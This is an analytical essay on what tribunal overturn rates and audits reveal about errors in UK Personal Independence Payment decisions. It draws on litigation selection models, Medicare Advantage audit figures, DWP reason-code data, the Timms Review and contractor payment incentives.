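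Plaintiff's probability − defendant's probability > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ sum at stake

If a trial would cost the two sides together £3,000 more than a settlement, and the claim is worth £10,000, their estimates of the claim's chance of success must differ by more than 30 percentage points for the case to go to trial.

In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee give an example of why close cases are the ones that reach court. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so at the costs above they go to trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the sides would disagree about the facts as much as before, but they would put the plaintiff's chance at about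 2.2% and 0.1%, and they would settle.

As both sides get better at predicting outcomes, the cases that are tried fall closer to the standard, with roughly half on each side. If the tribunal never errs, the ratio of *p* to *q* in the earlier formula then offsets any difference in the quality of the decisions. The ratio would be 9 for an agency with 10% of refusals wrong and 1.5 for one with 40% wrong, and both would have an overturn rate of 50%.

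Priest and Klein argued this with graphs, and Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, later proved that under the model's assumptions the win rate converges to 50% as prediction errors shrink towards zero, if the two sides have equal stakes. Real courts are far from that limit. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or lower elsewhere, which implies that parties predict rather badly. Nearly all the studies that looked for a 50% win rate failed to find one. The best support comes from the economist Joel Waldfogel, who found win rates close to 50% where few cases went to trial and far from 50% where many did.

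The broader claim that tried cases are not a random sample has much stronger support. In one study of American medical malpractice claims, experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried cases. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Anyone who judged the quality of care by the trials alone would have thought it better than it was.

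Benefit appeals do not fit the model's assumptions. DWP can revise a decision before the hearing, but it is supposed to apply the points rules, not settle according to its chances of winning. Many claimants have no lawyer and little idea how similar cases ended, so they are unlikely to predict the outcome accurately. The stakes are also unequal, because an award can make up a large part of a claimant's income but is a trivial sum to the department. Priest and Klein expected the side with more at stake to win more than half the time. A PIP overturn rate of 67% is consistent with that prediction, but also with a high share of wrong refusals.

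The rates for other benefits do not help to choose between these explanations. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, from April to June 2026 tribunals overturned 59% of the decisions they heard on Disability Living Allowance, which PIP replaced for working-age adults. They overturned 46% on Employment and Support Allowance, an incapacity benefit, and 45% on Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit. These figures could reflect differences in stakes, in advice, in the tests themselves or in the quality of decisions.

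Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's further claim that win rates can teach us nothing about the legal standard or the people applying it. Away from the limit, selection is only partial, and differences in win rates between decision-makers or over time can be informative. A sharp rise in the overturn rate after an agency changes its assessors or software is therefore some evidence about the change, as long as the same sorts of people keep appealing.

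### The selective labels problem

Machine learning researchers meet the same difficulty when they test a model on past decisions. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. The cases with a known outcome, or "label", are therefore those of defendants a judge thought safe to release, perhaps because of something the judge saw in court that the data do not record. A model that performs well on those cases may do badly on the defendants whom judges kept in jail.

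In a benefit system, the label is whether the decision was wrong. A decision receives a label only if the agency refuses the claim or awards less than the person wants, and the person then appeals. Awards that are too generous therefore almost never receive one.

Treating every decision that nobody overturned as correct hides a larger share of errors where fewer people appeal. For example, two towns might each have 200 wrong refusals. The first has a good advice centre, so 40% of the people wrongly refused appeal, compared with 5% in the second. If tribunals overturn 90% of the wrong refusals they hear, the records will show 72 errors in the first town and nine in the second. A model trained on those records to find doubtful refusals would send reviewers to the first town, where people already get help.

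Training on appealed cases alone avoids that mistake. But the model must then make predictions about people unlike any in its training data, and its accuracy on appeals does not show how good those predictions are. Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy relies on some judges releasing many more defendants than others. If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, the most lenient judges release defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, so those defendants' outcomes can be observed. The closest equivalent for benefits would be a place or period in which almost everyone appealed for reasons unconnected with the strength of their case. Such places are rare, so a random audit is a more dependable source of the missing labels.

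### Appeals and a random audit in Medicare Advantage

Both kinds of evidence exist for Medicare Advantage. The program covers medical treatment rather than disability income, but it also has entitlement rules, millions of refusals and a review process. Its insurers have a suspected motive for refusing claims, since they receive a fixed payment and keep what they do not spend.

According to a 2018 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, insurers reviewed about 863,000 appealed denials from 2014 to 2016 and fully or partly reversed 649,000 of them, or 75%. Patients and providers had appealed only 1.1% of the 101 million denials issued. If each reversal corrected an error, at least about 0.6% of all denials were wrong, but the error rate among unappealed denials is unknown. Most of the reversals concerned payment to providers for treatment that patients had already received. The inspectors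 did not read medical records, and they acknowledged that an insurer may reverse a reasonable denial because the appeal included new information.

Four years later the same office examined denials whether or not anyone had appealed. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of the denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. After removing ineligible cases, inspectors had 247 refusals to authorise treatment in advance and 183 refusals to pay for treatment. Coding experts checked each case against Medicare's coverage rules. Where the answer depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and the case counted as medically necessary only if a panel of three agreed.

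They estimated that 13% of the refusals to authorise treatment, and 18% of the refusals to pay, concerned requests that met the rules. The overturn rate on appeal that year was much higher. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, reports that patients and providers appealed 7.5% of authorisation denials in 2019 and that insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials appealed.

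The overturn rate overstated the error rate among all denials, yet most wrong denials were not corrected through appeals. The inspectors estimated that 3% of authorisation denials were wrong and were reversed within three months, mostly because someone appealed, while another 10% were wrong but had not been reversed. By that estimate, insurers had corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes.

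Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate of the missing quantities. Of every 100 authorisation denials, 13 were wrong, about 7.5 led to an appeal and insurers overturned about six. If three of those six were among the 13 wrong denials, wrongly refused patients appealed about 23% of the time and the others about 5%, a ratio of between four and five. Insurers would also have reversed about two-thirds of the appealed denials that the inspectors would have considered correct, far more than the 10% assumed for the invented agencies.

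Several things could explain that. Doctors may have supplied new documents, insurers may have given way in cases they could have defended, and some reversals of wrong denials will have come after the three-month limit. The estimate is also uncertain because 3% of 247 cases is only about seven, and the appeal figures cover more insurers and a whole year. The 13% is more reliable but still imprecise. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points, and this sample's more complicated design probably widens it.

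Even a good audit is affected by disputes about the rules. Many of the wrong denials arose because insurers applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the inspectors could not tell whether Medicare's managers would consider all of these criteria forbidden. Because the inspectors sampled only denials, the 13% is not an error rate for all decisions, and the audit cannot show whether wrong approvals were as common as wrong denials. In 2018 insurers denied 5% of authorisation requests, so if 13% of those denials were wrong, wrongful denials made up well under 1% of all requests.

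No later audit of the same kind is available to compare with the newer appeal figures. KFF reports that patients and providers appealed 11.5% of authorisation denials in 2024, about 1.5 times the 2019 share, and that insurers still overturned 80.7% of those appealed. If people had always appealed the strongest cases first, the additional appeals should have failed more often. They apparently did not, which suggests that many winnable cases remain among the denials nobody appeals, although the mix of denials may have changed since 2019.

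In June 2026, the inspector general published more detailed figures for care after a hospital stay. Insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and therapy to people leaving hospital. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compares this with the results for two more expensive settings. Multiplying the first two columns below gives the share of all denials that insurers reversed on appeal.

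| Type of facility | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | All denials overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The overturn rates differ by a factor of almost three, but the lower bounds on the error rates are close together. Skilled nursing denials may well be wrong more often, since so many of the appealed ones were overturned, but establishing this would require examining the 82% that were not appealed.

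KFF offers another explanation for the 95%. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically moves to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the insurer's public quality rating. When few patients appeal, it may be cheaper to give way to nearly all of them than to defend the original decisions. A high overturn rate would then partly reflect insurers' efforts to avoid losing at the next stage. The figures for other kinds of insurance are consistent with this. In KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed non-urgent denials in 2025. The rate was 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither has automatic independent review.

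A PIP tribunal is independent of DWP and has no rating to protect, so this distortion does not affect hearings. It could affect lapsed appeals, where the department chooses which decisions to defend.

### Errors in US disability awards

In *How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?* (2004), Benítez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust tried to estimate error rates without an audit, which requires someone to decide the right answer. They used a long-running survey of older Americans to find people who had applied for federal disability benefits between 1992 and 1996, and compared the final outcome, after any appeals, with what the applicants said in the survey about their ability to work.

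"How Large Are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process?" treats the government's final decision and the applicant's own report as noisy signals of a true disability status that nobody observes, and assumes that the errors in each cancel out on average. On that basis, it estimates that about 20% of the people who received benefits were not disabled and that about 60% of those turned down were. If the second figure is roughly right, a long-running appeals system can still leave most of its final refusals wrong.

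The estimates depend on the assumption that errors cancel out. Applicants may exaggerate their disability, even in a survey, to justify not working, or they may use a looser definition of being unable to work than the law does. Either would make the 60% too high and the 20% too low. The study is evidence that wrongful awards and wrongful refusals are both common, but it cannot show whether one outnumbers the other, because it assumes that the government's decisions are right on average. Under that assumption the two must be equal in number, and the percentages differ only because roughly three times as many applicants received benefits as were refused.

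### What the rise in UK appeals could reveal

Appeals in Britain have recently risen sharply, giving a chance to learn about cases that would previously have gone unheard. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* records 46,000 new social security appeals in April to June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. PIP appeals rose by 52%, Universal Credit appeals by 48% and Disability Living Allowance appeals by 187%. The Ministry of Justice says it is too early to tell whether the trend will continue.

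Suppose that PIP appeals at the old volume would still have succeeded at hearings 67% of the time. The success rate of the extra appeals can then be worked out from the new overall rate:

Success rate of extra appeals = (1.52 × new overturn rate − 67%) ÷ 0.52

If the overall rate stays at 67%, the extra appeals succeed as often as the old ones. If it falls to 60%, the extra appeals succeed 47% of the time, and if it falls to 50%, only 17% of the time. A modest fall in the overall rate can therefore mean that the extra appeals succeed much less often than the old ones.

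How to interpret the answer depends on why appeals increased. Rizzotti and Tomlinson distinguish between more applications, different decisions by the agency and a greater readiness to appeal. With the same number of assessments, the fall in DWP's award rate from 50% to 44% would produce only 12% more refusals. Other causes would have to raise appeals by about a further 36% to account for the 52% increase, and the increases in appeals for other benefits suggest that some of these causes have little to do with PIP assessments.

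If the extra appeals come mostly from people who would have received an award a year earlier, a high success rate would be evidence that the stricter decisions are wrong, and a low rate would be evidence that the old awards were too generous. If people are instead more willing to challenge the same kinds of decision, the appeals will test refusals that used to go unchallenged. A high success rate would then mean that the old overturn rate reflected a wider problem, as at agency B. To distinguish between these explanations, DWP would need to publish outcomes by the date of the original decision and the points the assessor gave, and include the appeals it concedes.

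Many of these appeals will probably not be decided until mid-2027. The tribunal's recent average speed would put the results between December 2026 and March 2027, but it closed only 31,000 social security cases in the quarter, and at that pace the backlog alone would take about a year to clear. The first appeals to close will include a disproportionate number that DWP concedes or claimants withdraw, so early figures will be a poor guide to the rest.

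## Why tribunals reverse decisions and how accurate assessors' reports are

In the estimates so far, a tribunal's reversal counts as the correction of an error, with an allowance for the tribunal's own mistakes. The estimates don't show whose error it was. A panel may reverse a refusal because it has a document that DWP never received, because the claimant explains something at the hearing that the papers leave out, because it judges the same facts differently, or because DWP applied the wrong legal test. A reversal based on a medical letter reflects badly on the assessor if the letter was in the file and went unread, but not if it was written after the refusal.

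### Scoring a walk to the shop

PIP's "moving around" activity gives points according to how far the claimant can stand and then move.

| Distance | Points |
| --- | --- |
| More than 200 metres | 0 |
| More than 50 and up to 200 metres | 4 |
| More than 20 and up to 50 metres, unaided | 8 |
| More than 20 and up to 50 metres, with an aid such as a stick | 10 |
| 20 metres or less | 12 |

Under Regulation 4 of the PIP regulations, a distance counts only if the claimant can cover it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and within a reasonable time. "Repeatedly" means as often as the person would reasonably need to. A reasonable time is at most twice as long as someone without the disability would normally take.

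Ruth, an invented claimant, has arthritis in both hips and walks to a shop 150 metres from her home. The assessor writes in the report that she "walks to the local shop, about 150 metres" and gives her four points. She has no other difficulty with mobility, so she has too few points to get the mobility component.

The report leaves out the pain and the recovery time. Ruth's hips begin to hurt badly after about 40 metres. She stops three times, takes seven minutes to reach the shop, and has to sit for an hour before she can walk any distance again. Someone without arthritis would need about two minutes, so the limit for a reasonable time is four. Ruth therefore can't walk the 150 metres in a reasonable time, and she probably can't walk it repeatedly or to an acceptable standard either. She can walk 40 metres in under a minute, without much pain, and do it again whenever she needs to. That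 gives her eight points and the standard rate. If she needed an hour's rest after 20 metres, she would get twelve points and the enhanced rate.

A tribunal that learns all this will reverse the refusal, but the ground it gives will depend on where the missing facts turn up.

| Where the facts about pain and recovery were | Likely ground of reversal | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a physiotherapist's letter that Ruth first produced for the appeal | New document | Nobody obtained the letter earlier, or it did not yet exist |
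| In Ruth's questionnaire | Different judgement on the same facts | The assessor and the case manager overlooked them |
| In what Ruth told the assessor | Oral evidence | The report was inaccurate |
| Nowhere, because the assessor asked only whether she could get to the shop | Oral evidence | The interview was inadequate |
| In the report, but the assessor thought that finishing the walk was enough | Error of law | The assessor applied the wrong test |

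DWP's refusal was an error in every row. The ground of reversal is an ambiguous clue to the cause, because "oral evidence" covers both a bad report and a bad interview. It would also cover an interview in which the assessor asked the right question and Ruth said she was fine.

### What DWP's reason codes show

When a tribunal overturns a decision at a hearing, DWP records only one reason from the tribunal's decision notice in the PIP computer system, even if the panel had several. In February 2024 DWP gave Parliament the figures for every year since 2014. The totals below are sums of its rounded counts.

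| Year | Decisions overturned | New documents | Oral evidence | Same facts, different conclusion | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 1,500 | 6% | 75% | 14% | 4% |
| 2015 | 21,900 | 9% | 67% | 13% | 10% |
| 2016 | 42,100 | 15% | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| 2017 | 53,300 | 9% | 50% | 26% | 15% |
| 2018 | 58,200 | 8% | 43% | 36% | 13% |
| 2019 | 60,500 | 4% | 43% | 41% | 12% |
| 2020 | 44,800 | 4% | 26% | 58% | 11% |
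| 2021 | 27,400 | 1% | 32% | 60% | 7% |
| 2022 | 27,600 | 1% | 32% | 61% | 7% |
| 2023 (to September) | 31,600 | 1% | 37% | 56% | 6% |

Across the whole period, DWP recorded about 369,000 reversals. It attributed 43% to oral evidence, 40% to a different conclusion on substantially the same facts, and only 6% to new documents.

None of the codes identifies an error of law. If the assessor had written down Ruth's pain and still given her four points, DWP could have filed the reversal under "same facts" or under "other", which contains about 41,000 cases without further explanation. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the codes how often assessors misunderstand the reliability test, although clearer guidance or training could fix that kind of fault.

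DWP warns that the figures come from a complex match across several data sets and that it may revise them. They are also hard to compare with other releases. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, cites a freedom of information response for 2019/20 in which "same facts" accounted for 32% of overturned decisions and the most common reason accounted for 34%. The parliamentary series for PIP has 41% under "same facts" in 2019 and 58% in 2020, so combining the two sources into a single trend would be misleading.

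### The dispute about new evidence

In April 2016 Justin Tomlinson, the minister for disabled people, told MPs that when DWP or a tribunal changes a PIP decision, additional evidence is the reason more often than not. When an MP asked for the statistical basis, he cited internal DWP data for 2015/16. According to two further answers, reproduced in UKPOL's *Madeleine Moon* (2016) and *Neil Coyle* (2016), new oral evidence was the leading reason for 66% of recorded reversals and new documentary evidence for 9%, a total of 75%.

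The argument has some force, because a case manager can decide only on the file, and some claimants fill in the questionnaire briefly, have no adviser, and do not know which details earn points. A tribunal can question them in person and get these details. If a claimant told the assessor nothing about pain and then described it fully at the hearing, the original decision may have been the best DWP could make.

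But nearly all of the 75% was oral evidence, and Benefits and Work objects that cogent oral evidence need not be new evidence. A panel may simply believe a claimant whom the assessor did not. More fundamentally, the consultation exists to obtain oral evidence, and DWP pays a health professional to ask how the claimant manages each activity. If the claimant's answers to a panel many months later settle the case, somebody should explain why their answers to the assessor did not. Deterioration in the meantime cannot explain this, because UK law confines the tribunal to the claimant's circumstances at the time of DWP's decision.

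The codes put rough limits on the share of reversals that new evidence could explain. In 2022 that share was between 1%, if a competent assessor could have obtained all the oral evidence, and 33%, if a competent assessor could have obtained none of it. For 2015 the range was 9% to 76%. The minister's "more often than not" could therefore have been true in 2016, on a generous reading of the oral evidence. By 2022 it could not be true even on that reading, because DWP itself attributed 61% of reversals to a different view of substantially the same facts.

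Ministers' explanations have changed in the same way. In an exchange reproduced in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*, Tom Pursglove, a later minister for disabled people, listed reasons why tribunals overturn decisions, starting with panels "drawing different conclusions on the same evidence" and ending with new written evidence.

Critics have also overstated their case. Disability Rights UK's *7 in 10 PIP appeals won on the same evidence* conflates two percentages in its headline. Claimants were winning about 70% of hearings, and 59% of those wins fell under "same facts", so claimants won about four in ten hearings (41%) on the same facts.

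### Why "same facts" reversals became more common

The share of reversals under "same facts" more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2022. One interpretation is that DWP became worse at weighing evidence, or at least no better. Rightsnet (2022), a website for welfare rights advisers, pointed out that the share rose significantly after a new DWP approach in 2019 gave case managers more time to collect evidence and talk to claimants.

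The share of reversals based on the same facts could rise even if the new approach worked. If DWP collects missing letters earlier, fewer appeals will depend on them, and disagreements about the same facts will make up more of the remaining reversals. Reversals because of new documents fell from 2,600 in 2019 to 200 in 2022. "Same facts" reversals also fell, from 24,600 to 16,700, though tribunals were deciding fewer appeals.

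Of every 100 PIP appeals cleared in 2019-20, tribunals overturned 54 at a hearing, and in 2022-23 they overturned 47. Applying the share of reversals under each reason code in 2019 and 2022 to those figures gives about 22 "same facts" reversals per 100 appeals in the earlier year and 29 in the later one. Oral-evidence reversals fell from about 23 to 15, so the total for the two codes barely changed, from 45 to 44. The calculation is approximate because it mixes calendar and financial years, but it suggests that much of the change in recorded reasons was a shift of cases from the oral-evidence code to the "same facts" code.

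The pandemic probably caused part of that shift. The largest jump came in 2020, when tribunals replaced many in-person hearings with telephone hearings and decisions based on documents alone. A panel that never speaks to the claimant cannot give oral evidence as its reason. The pandemic does not explain the earlier rise from 13% to 41%, which could reflect better evidence-gathering, worse decisions or new habits in writing and coding decision notices. Those habits could matter because a panel that hears Ruth describe her pain, and finds the same account in her questionnaire, could honestly give either reason.

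The trend is therefore weak evidence that assessments have deteriorated. The number of reversals is stronger evidence of a problem, because in every year from 2018 to 2022 tribunals reversed more than 16,000 decisions for which, by DWP's classification, the department already had substantially the same facts as the tribunal.

### Telling missing evidence from a failed interview

Dates would resolve many disputes about documents. If Ruth named her physiotherapist on her form, DWP or the assessor could have asked for the physiotherapist's letter to her doctor, unless it was written after DWP's decision. Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with benefit claims, wants claimants to be able to ask DWP to collect evidence for them. That would also make responsibility clearer, because DWP would be at fault if a document the claimant had asked it to collect was missing.

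Oral evidence is harder to classify, and an auditor would need the questionnaire, a recording of the consultation, the assessor's report and the tribunal's findings on each activity. If Ruth describes the hour's rest on the recording and the report omits it, the report is inaccurate. If the assessor never asks what happens after she reaches the shop, the interview was inadequate. If the assessor asks and she says she is fine, DWP's argument holds in her case, unless something else in the file should have led the assessor to ask more.

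The sample need not be large, even though DWP recorded 11,800 oral-evidence reversals in the first nine months of 2023. If auditors drew 400 such reversals at random and found that in half of them the claimant had already given the assessor the decisive facts, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The result would show how many of these reversals came from faulty reports. Measuring how many of all reports are faulty would require a separate random sample of consultations, including those that ended in an award.

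DWP already collects some explanations for its losses from presenting officers, the staff who put its case at hearings. It uses trends in this feedback to inform later decisions and passes them to health professionals. But DWP told Parliament in January 2024 that the feedback is local and case by case, and that the department has no plans to consolidate and publish it, so outsiders have only one code per appeal.

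### What a recording proves

An audio recording proves what the claimant and the assessor said and what neither mentioned, but not that the claimant was telling the truth or that a good day was typical. It also misses most of what the assessor saw, such as a limp, a tremor or the way the claimant got out of a chair. An auditor should listen to the recording rather than rely on an automatic transcript, which can contain errors.

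Assessors sometimes draw conclusions from what they notice without telling the claimant, and audio recordings are little help in checking those conclusions. In September 2023 Sir Stephen Timms, who then chaired the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee, called such "covert assessment" a serious and real problem. In the same debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disability Benefits* (2023), he argued for recording assessments by default, with a proper opt-out. Without routine recording, he said, "we will never get the feedback needed to put these serious problems right". He also asked whether DWP had considered how recording would affect mandatory reconsideration. At that stage, a case manager could check a disputed sentence in the report against the audio without waiting for a tribunal.

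Default recording would also produce much better data than recording on request. People who ask for a recording may already distrust the process or have had a bad assessment before, and assessors may take unusual care with the consultations they know are being recorded, so reports from those consultations could be better or worse than average. Default recording would cover nearly everyone who didn't opt out, and auditors could sample the recordings at random.

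Timms later became the minister responsible. In October 2026 the MP Tom Morrison asked what rules apply to assessors' consultation notes, their notes on paper-based reviews, and audio recordings. Timms referred him to six pages of the contract with the assessment companies, which set requirements for creating, keeping and providing all three. He did not say what share of consultations the companies record. The notes matter most for claims that an assessor settles on paper, because there is no conversation to record.

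### How often reports are inaccurate

Many claimants say their report misdescribed them, but no published estimate of how often this happens uses a random sample of consultations. The most extensive recent testimony comes from the Timms Review, which the government set up in 2025 after its planned changes to PIP eligibility failed to win Parliament's support. Timms led it with co-chairs Sharon Brennan and Clenton Farquharson and a steering group made up mostly of disabled people.

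The review's July 2026 interim report drew on tens of thousands of responses to a call for evidence. AI software sorted the responses into themes, and human reviewers checked the results. About 70% of responses raised issues with the assessment, and about 45% mentioned that fluctuating conditions are difficult to capture. Respondents repeatedly said that assessors and case managers overlooked or undervalued medical evidence, and that this contributed to inaccuracies and misrepresentation in reports.

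Their accounts often resemble Ruth's case. Many said that assessors asked only whether they could complete a task, not whether they could do it safely, repeatedly, to an acceptable standard and in a reasonable time. One respondent remembered the assessor saying that "it didn't matter if I would be in pain during an activity". Others said that assessors treated a coping strategy or a job as proof that they needed no help. Such a report can be accurate in every sentence and still lead to the wrong score, because the assessor has recorded what the person did without recording how hard it was for them.

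These responses are good evidence of the kinds of fault that occur but not of how often they occur, because people chose whether to respond and those with a grievance had more reason to. The same is true of the Cystic Fibrosis Trust's submission, in which nine in ten cystic fibrosis health professionals reported that assessors do not adequately account for fluctuating conditions. These professionals know the illness well, but they mostly hear about assessments from their patients. Complaints, like appeals, reveal only mistakes that go against the claimant, so the testimony cannot show whether inaccurate reports lean towards refusal.

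The review's respondents said the process worked best for people with stable, visible and predictable conditions. If assessors record fatigue, pain and mental illness less accurately, many of the people they misdescribe may be too ill to appeal. An auditor who looked only at appeals would then underestimate how inaccurate reports are for people with these conditions.

A 2021 audit by the Government Internal Audit Agency may contain more systematic evidence. It followed a DWP review in 2020-21 of the case of "Customer 23", a claimant who had died or suffered serious harm after a telephone assessment. According to Disability News Service's *Information Commission orders DWP to release secret report* (2026), the review found that the assessment "was not of required standard" and that the decision-maker had not considered all the available evidence. This was a single case, and DWP carries out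 these reviews only when it suspects that its own actions contributed to serious harm. But senior officials then asked whether reports in general were sound, and the agency examined the quality of telephone assessments.

DWP refused to release the audit, arguing that it was candid and that publishing it would discourage frankness in future audits. In October 2026 the Information Commission ordered its release, citing a strong public interest and the five years that had passed. DWP said it would respond in due course. DWP had also obtained a "substantial assurance" about the quality of future reports, but it is unclear who gave this assurance.

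What the audit can show about accuracy depends on what the auditors compared. An auditor who reads only the assessor's report can check whether it is complete, consistent and properly justified. Ruth's report might pass, because a walk of 150 metres does match the four-point descriptor. The auditor would find the omission only by reading her questionnaire, hearing the consultation or speaking to her. The same limit applies to the quality checks that partly determine how much the assessment companies are paid.

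### The Timms Review's final report

The review published its final report on 24 November 2026. According to the summary in DWP's *Timms Review of Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the review found that PIP is no longer fit for purpose, partly because the assessment concentrates on what people cannot do and does not properly reflect fluctuating and cumulative conditions. It makes 15 recommendations for the current system, including a better questionnaire, clearer guidance and better assessment of fluctuating conditions.

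For the longer term, it proposes a new assessment of each person's barriers, aspirations and extra costs, with a fast track for people who have serious, well-evidenced conditions. Claimants would build a digital profile so they don't have to repeat information. According to the Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026), they could upload medical letters to a single online system and get independent help with the application, for example from a charity.

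If this works, fewer claimants should bring evidence to a tribunal that DWP has never seen. The share of reversals under "same facts" could then rise even as decisions improve. DWP would also find it harder to blame missing documents, because the system would show when each one arrived.

The new assessment might make disagreement more common. Two people can measure whether a claimant walked 40 metres, but they may differ widely on how much a barrier to taking part in everyday life should count. This will depend on how precisely the government writes the new criteria.

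The government immediately committed to a fast track and to fewer unnecessary award reviews. Neither commitment addresses the accuracy of reports for people who still have a full assessment. The government will respond to the other recommendations later, and it required the review to keep within existing forecasts of PIP spending. Disability News Service's *Timms Review opens door to government cuts* (2026) relays a Guardian report that ministers are working on reforms under which some people would receive more, some less, and many would lose their benefits altogether. If the entitlement rules change that much, a later rise or fall in the overturn rate will not show whether assessors have become more accurate, because they will be applying a different test.

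### When tribunals disagree with each other

A reversal is strong evidence of an error if any competent panel would have reached the same result, but competent panels would plainly disagree on some questions. For example, they have to judge how much pain makes a walk fall below an acceptable standard, and four points depend on the answer.

Even judges have disagreed about what the rules mean. One of PIP's two mobility activities concerns planning and following journeys. Single judges of the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, gave conflicting rulings on whether severe psychological distress could count towards it. In *MH v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2016), a panel of three judges decided that it could. Until then, two people with the same anxiety could have had different results because their panels followed different precedents. The Upper Tribunal can resolve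 conflicts like this about the law, but it does not normally decide whether a particular claimant's pain is bad enough to qualify.

Suppose tribunals hear 200 appeals. In 100 of them every panel would reverse DWP's decision, in 40 every panel would uphold it, and in the other 60 half of all panels would reverse it. Tribunals would overturn about 130 decisions, a rate of 65%. If a second set of panels heard the same 200 cases, the rate would still be about 65%, but the two sets would disagree in about 30 cases. Every panel would agree that DWP was wrong in 100 of the 130 reversals, but in the other 30 or so, half of all panels would have upheld its decision.

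The code for "same facts, different conclusion" mixes these two groups. It covers reversals where the panel found an ignored hospital letter in the file, as well as those where it judged the same walking slightly more generously. The size of the change in points would help to separate them.

If a tribunal assigns cases to panels more or less at random, comparing the panels' overturn rates is an easy way to look for inconsistency. Rates will vary somewhat by chance. Among panels that each hear 200 appeals and have the same underlying rate of 65%, most will overturn between 58% and 72%. A wider spread would mean that some panels are stricter than others. A narrow spread would be less informative, because two panels can overturn the same share of decisions and still disagree about which ones. To measure that disagreement, two panels would have to decide the same cases independently.

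Even a second hearing would not detect a bias that all panels share. DWP does not send a presenting officer to every hearing, and a panel that hears only from the claimant may believe them too readily. Panels may also be too sceptical of people who explain themselves badly. A PIP audit could use a panel of three, as the Medicare Advantage inspectors did. Each reviewer would examine the file alone, without knowing the outcome of any appeal. The audit should report unanimous findings of error separately from split ones.

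## What assessors and contractors are rewarded for

Suppose an audit found that most mistaken PIP reports leave out difficulties the claimant had described. That finding would not explain why assessors left them out. They might have too many cases or too little training, or their employer might earn more when they finish quickly. More staff would help overworked assessors, and better training would help undertrained ones, but neither would achieve much if the company still earned more from faster assessments.

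### Paying for speed when nobody can measure listening

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out economists' standard account of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. It introduces the problem with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills tested. One teacher in South Carolina passed her pupils the answers to improve her own rating.

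In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks. A bonus for one task makes the worker try harder at it, but may also draw attention away from the others. A PIP assessor, for example, has to work quickly and listen carefully, and DWP can count finished reports much more easily than it can measure listening. If only speed is measurable and the assessor does not mind risk, the model's formula for the best bonus reduces to:

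Best bonus for speed = value of extra speed − (listening lost per unit of extra speed × value of listening)

Suppose one more unit of effort on speed is worth £10 and one more unit on listening is worth £20. If assessors give up a quarter of a unit of listening for each extra unit of speed, the best bonus for speed is £5. If they give up half a unit, the best bonus is zero, and if they give up more, DWP should pay them to slow down. If listening well instead helps assessors write their reports faster, a bonus for speed also encourages listening and should be higher than £10. When measured speed depends partly on luck and assessors dislike risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

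Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, using a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can see whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose a job done without any such care is worthless, and effort spent on finishing on time reduces the effort left for care by the same amount. Then with any bonus for punctuality, the builder will put all their effort into finishing on time, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. A fixed price works because the model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the customer asks.

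PIP assessors are nurses, physiotherapists and other registered professionals, and many of them presumably want to get their reports right, so no realistic bonus would make them stop listening altogether. DWP also pays the companies rather than the assessors, and managers can weaken or strengthen the incentive before it reaches their staff. The model therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. Rewards for volume should be weaker when listening is harder to measure.

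### How DWP pays the companies

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) commissions about 2 million assessments a year for PIP and other benefits, according to its *Functional Assessment Clinical Assurance and Training Services (FACATS)* (2025). Each region has a single supplier. The DWP's *Schedule 7.1 Charges and Invoicing*, part of the current contracts, explains how suppliers' payments are calculated.

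DWP reimburses the company's allowable costs and adds a fee. Under a flat price per report, the company would keep all the money it saved by spending less time on each one. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by the economists Laffont and Tirole showing that a concern for quality can explain cost-reimbursement contracts, since a supplier that recovers its costs has less to gain from skimping.

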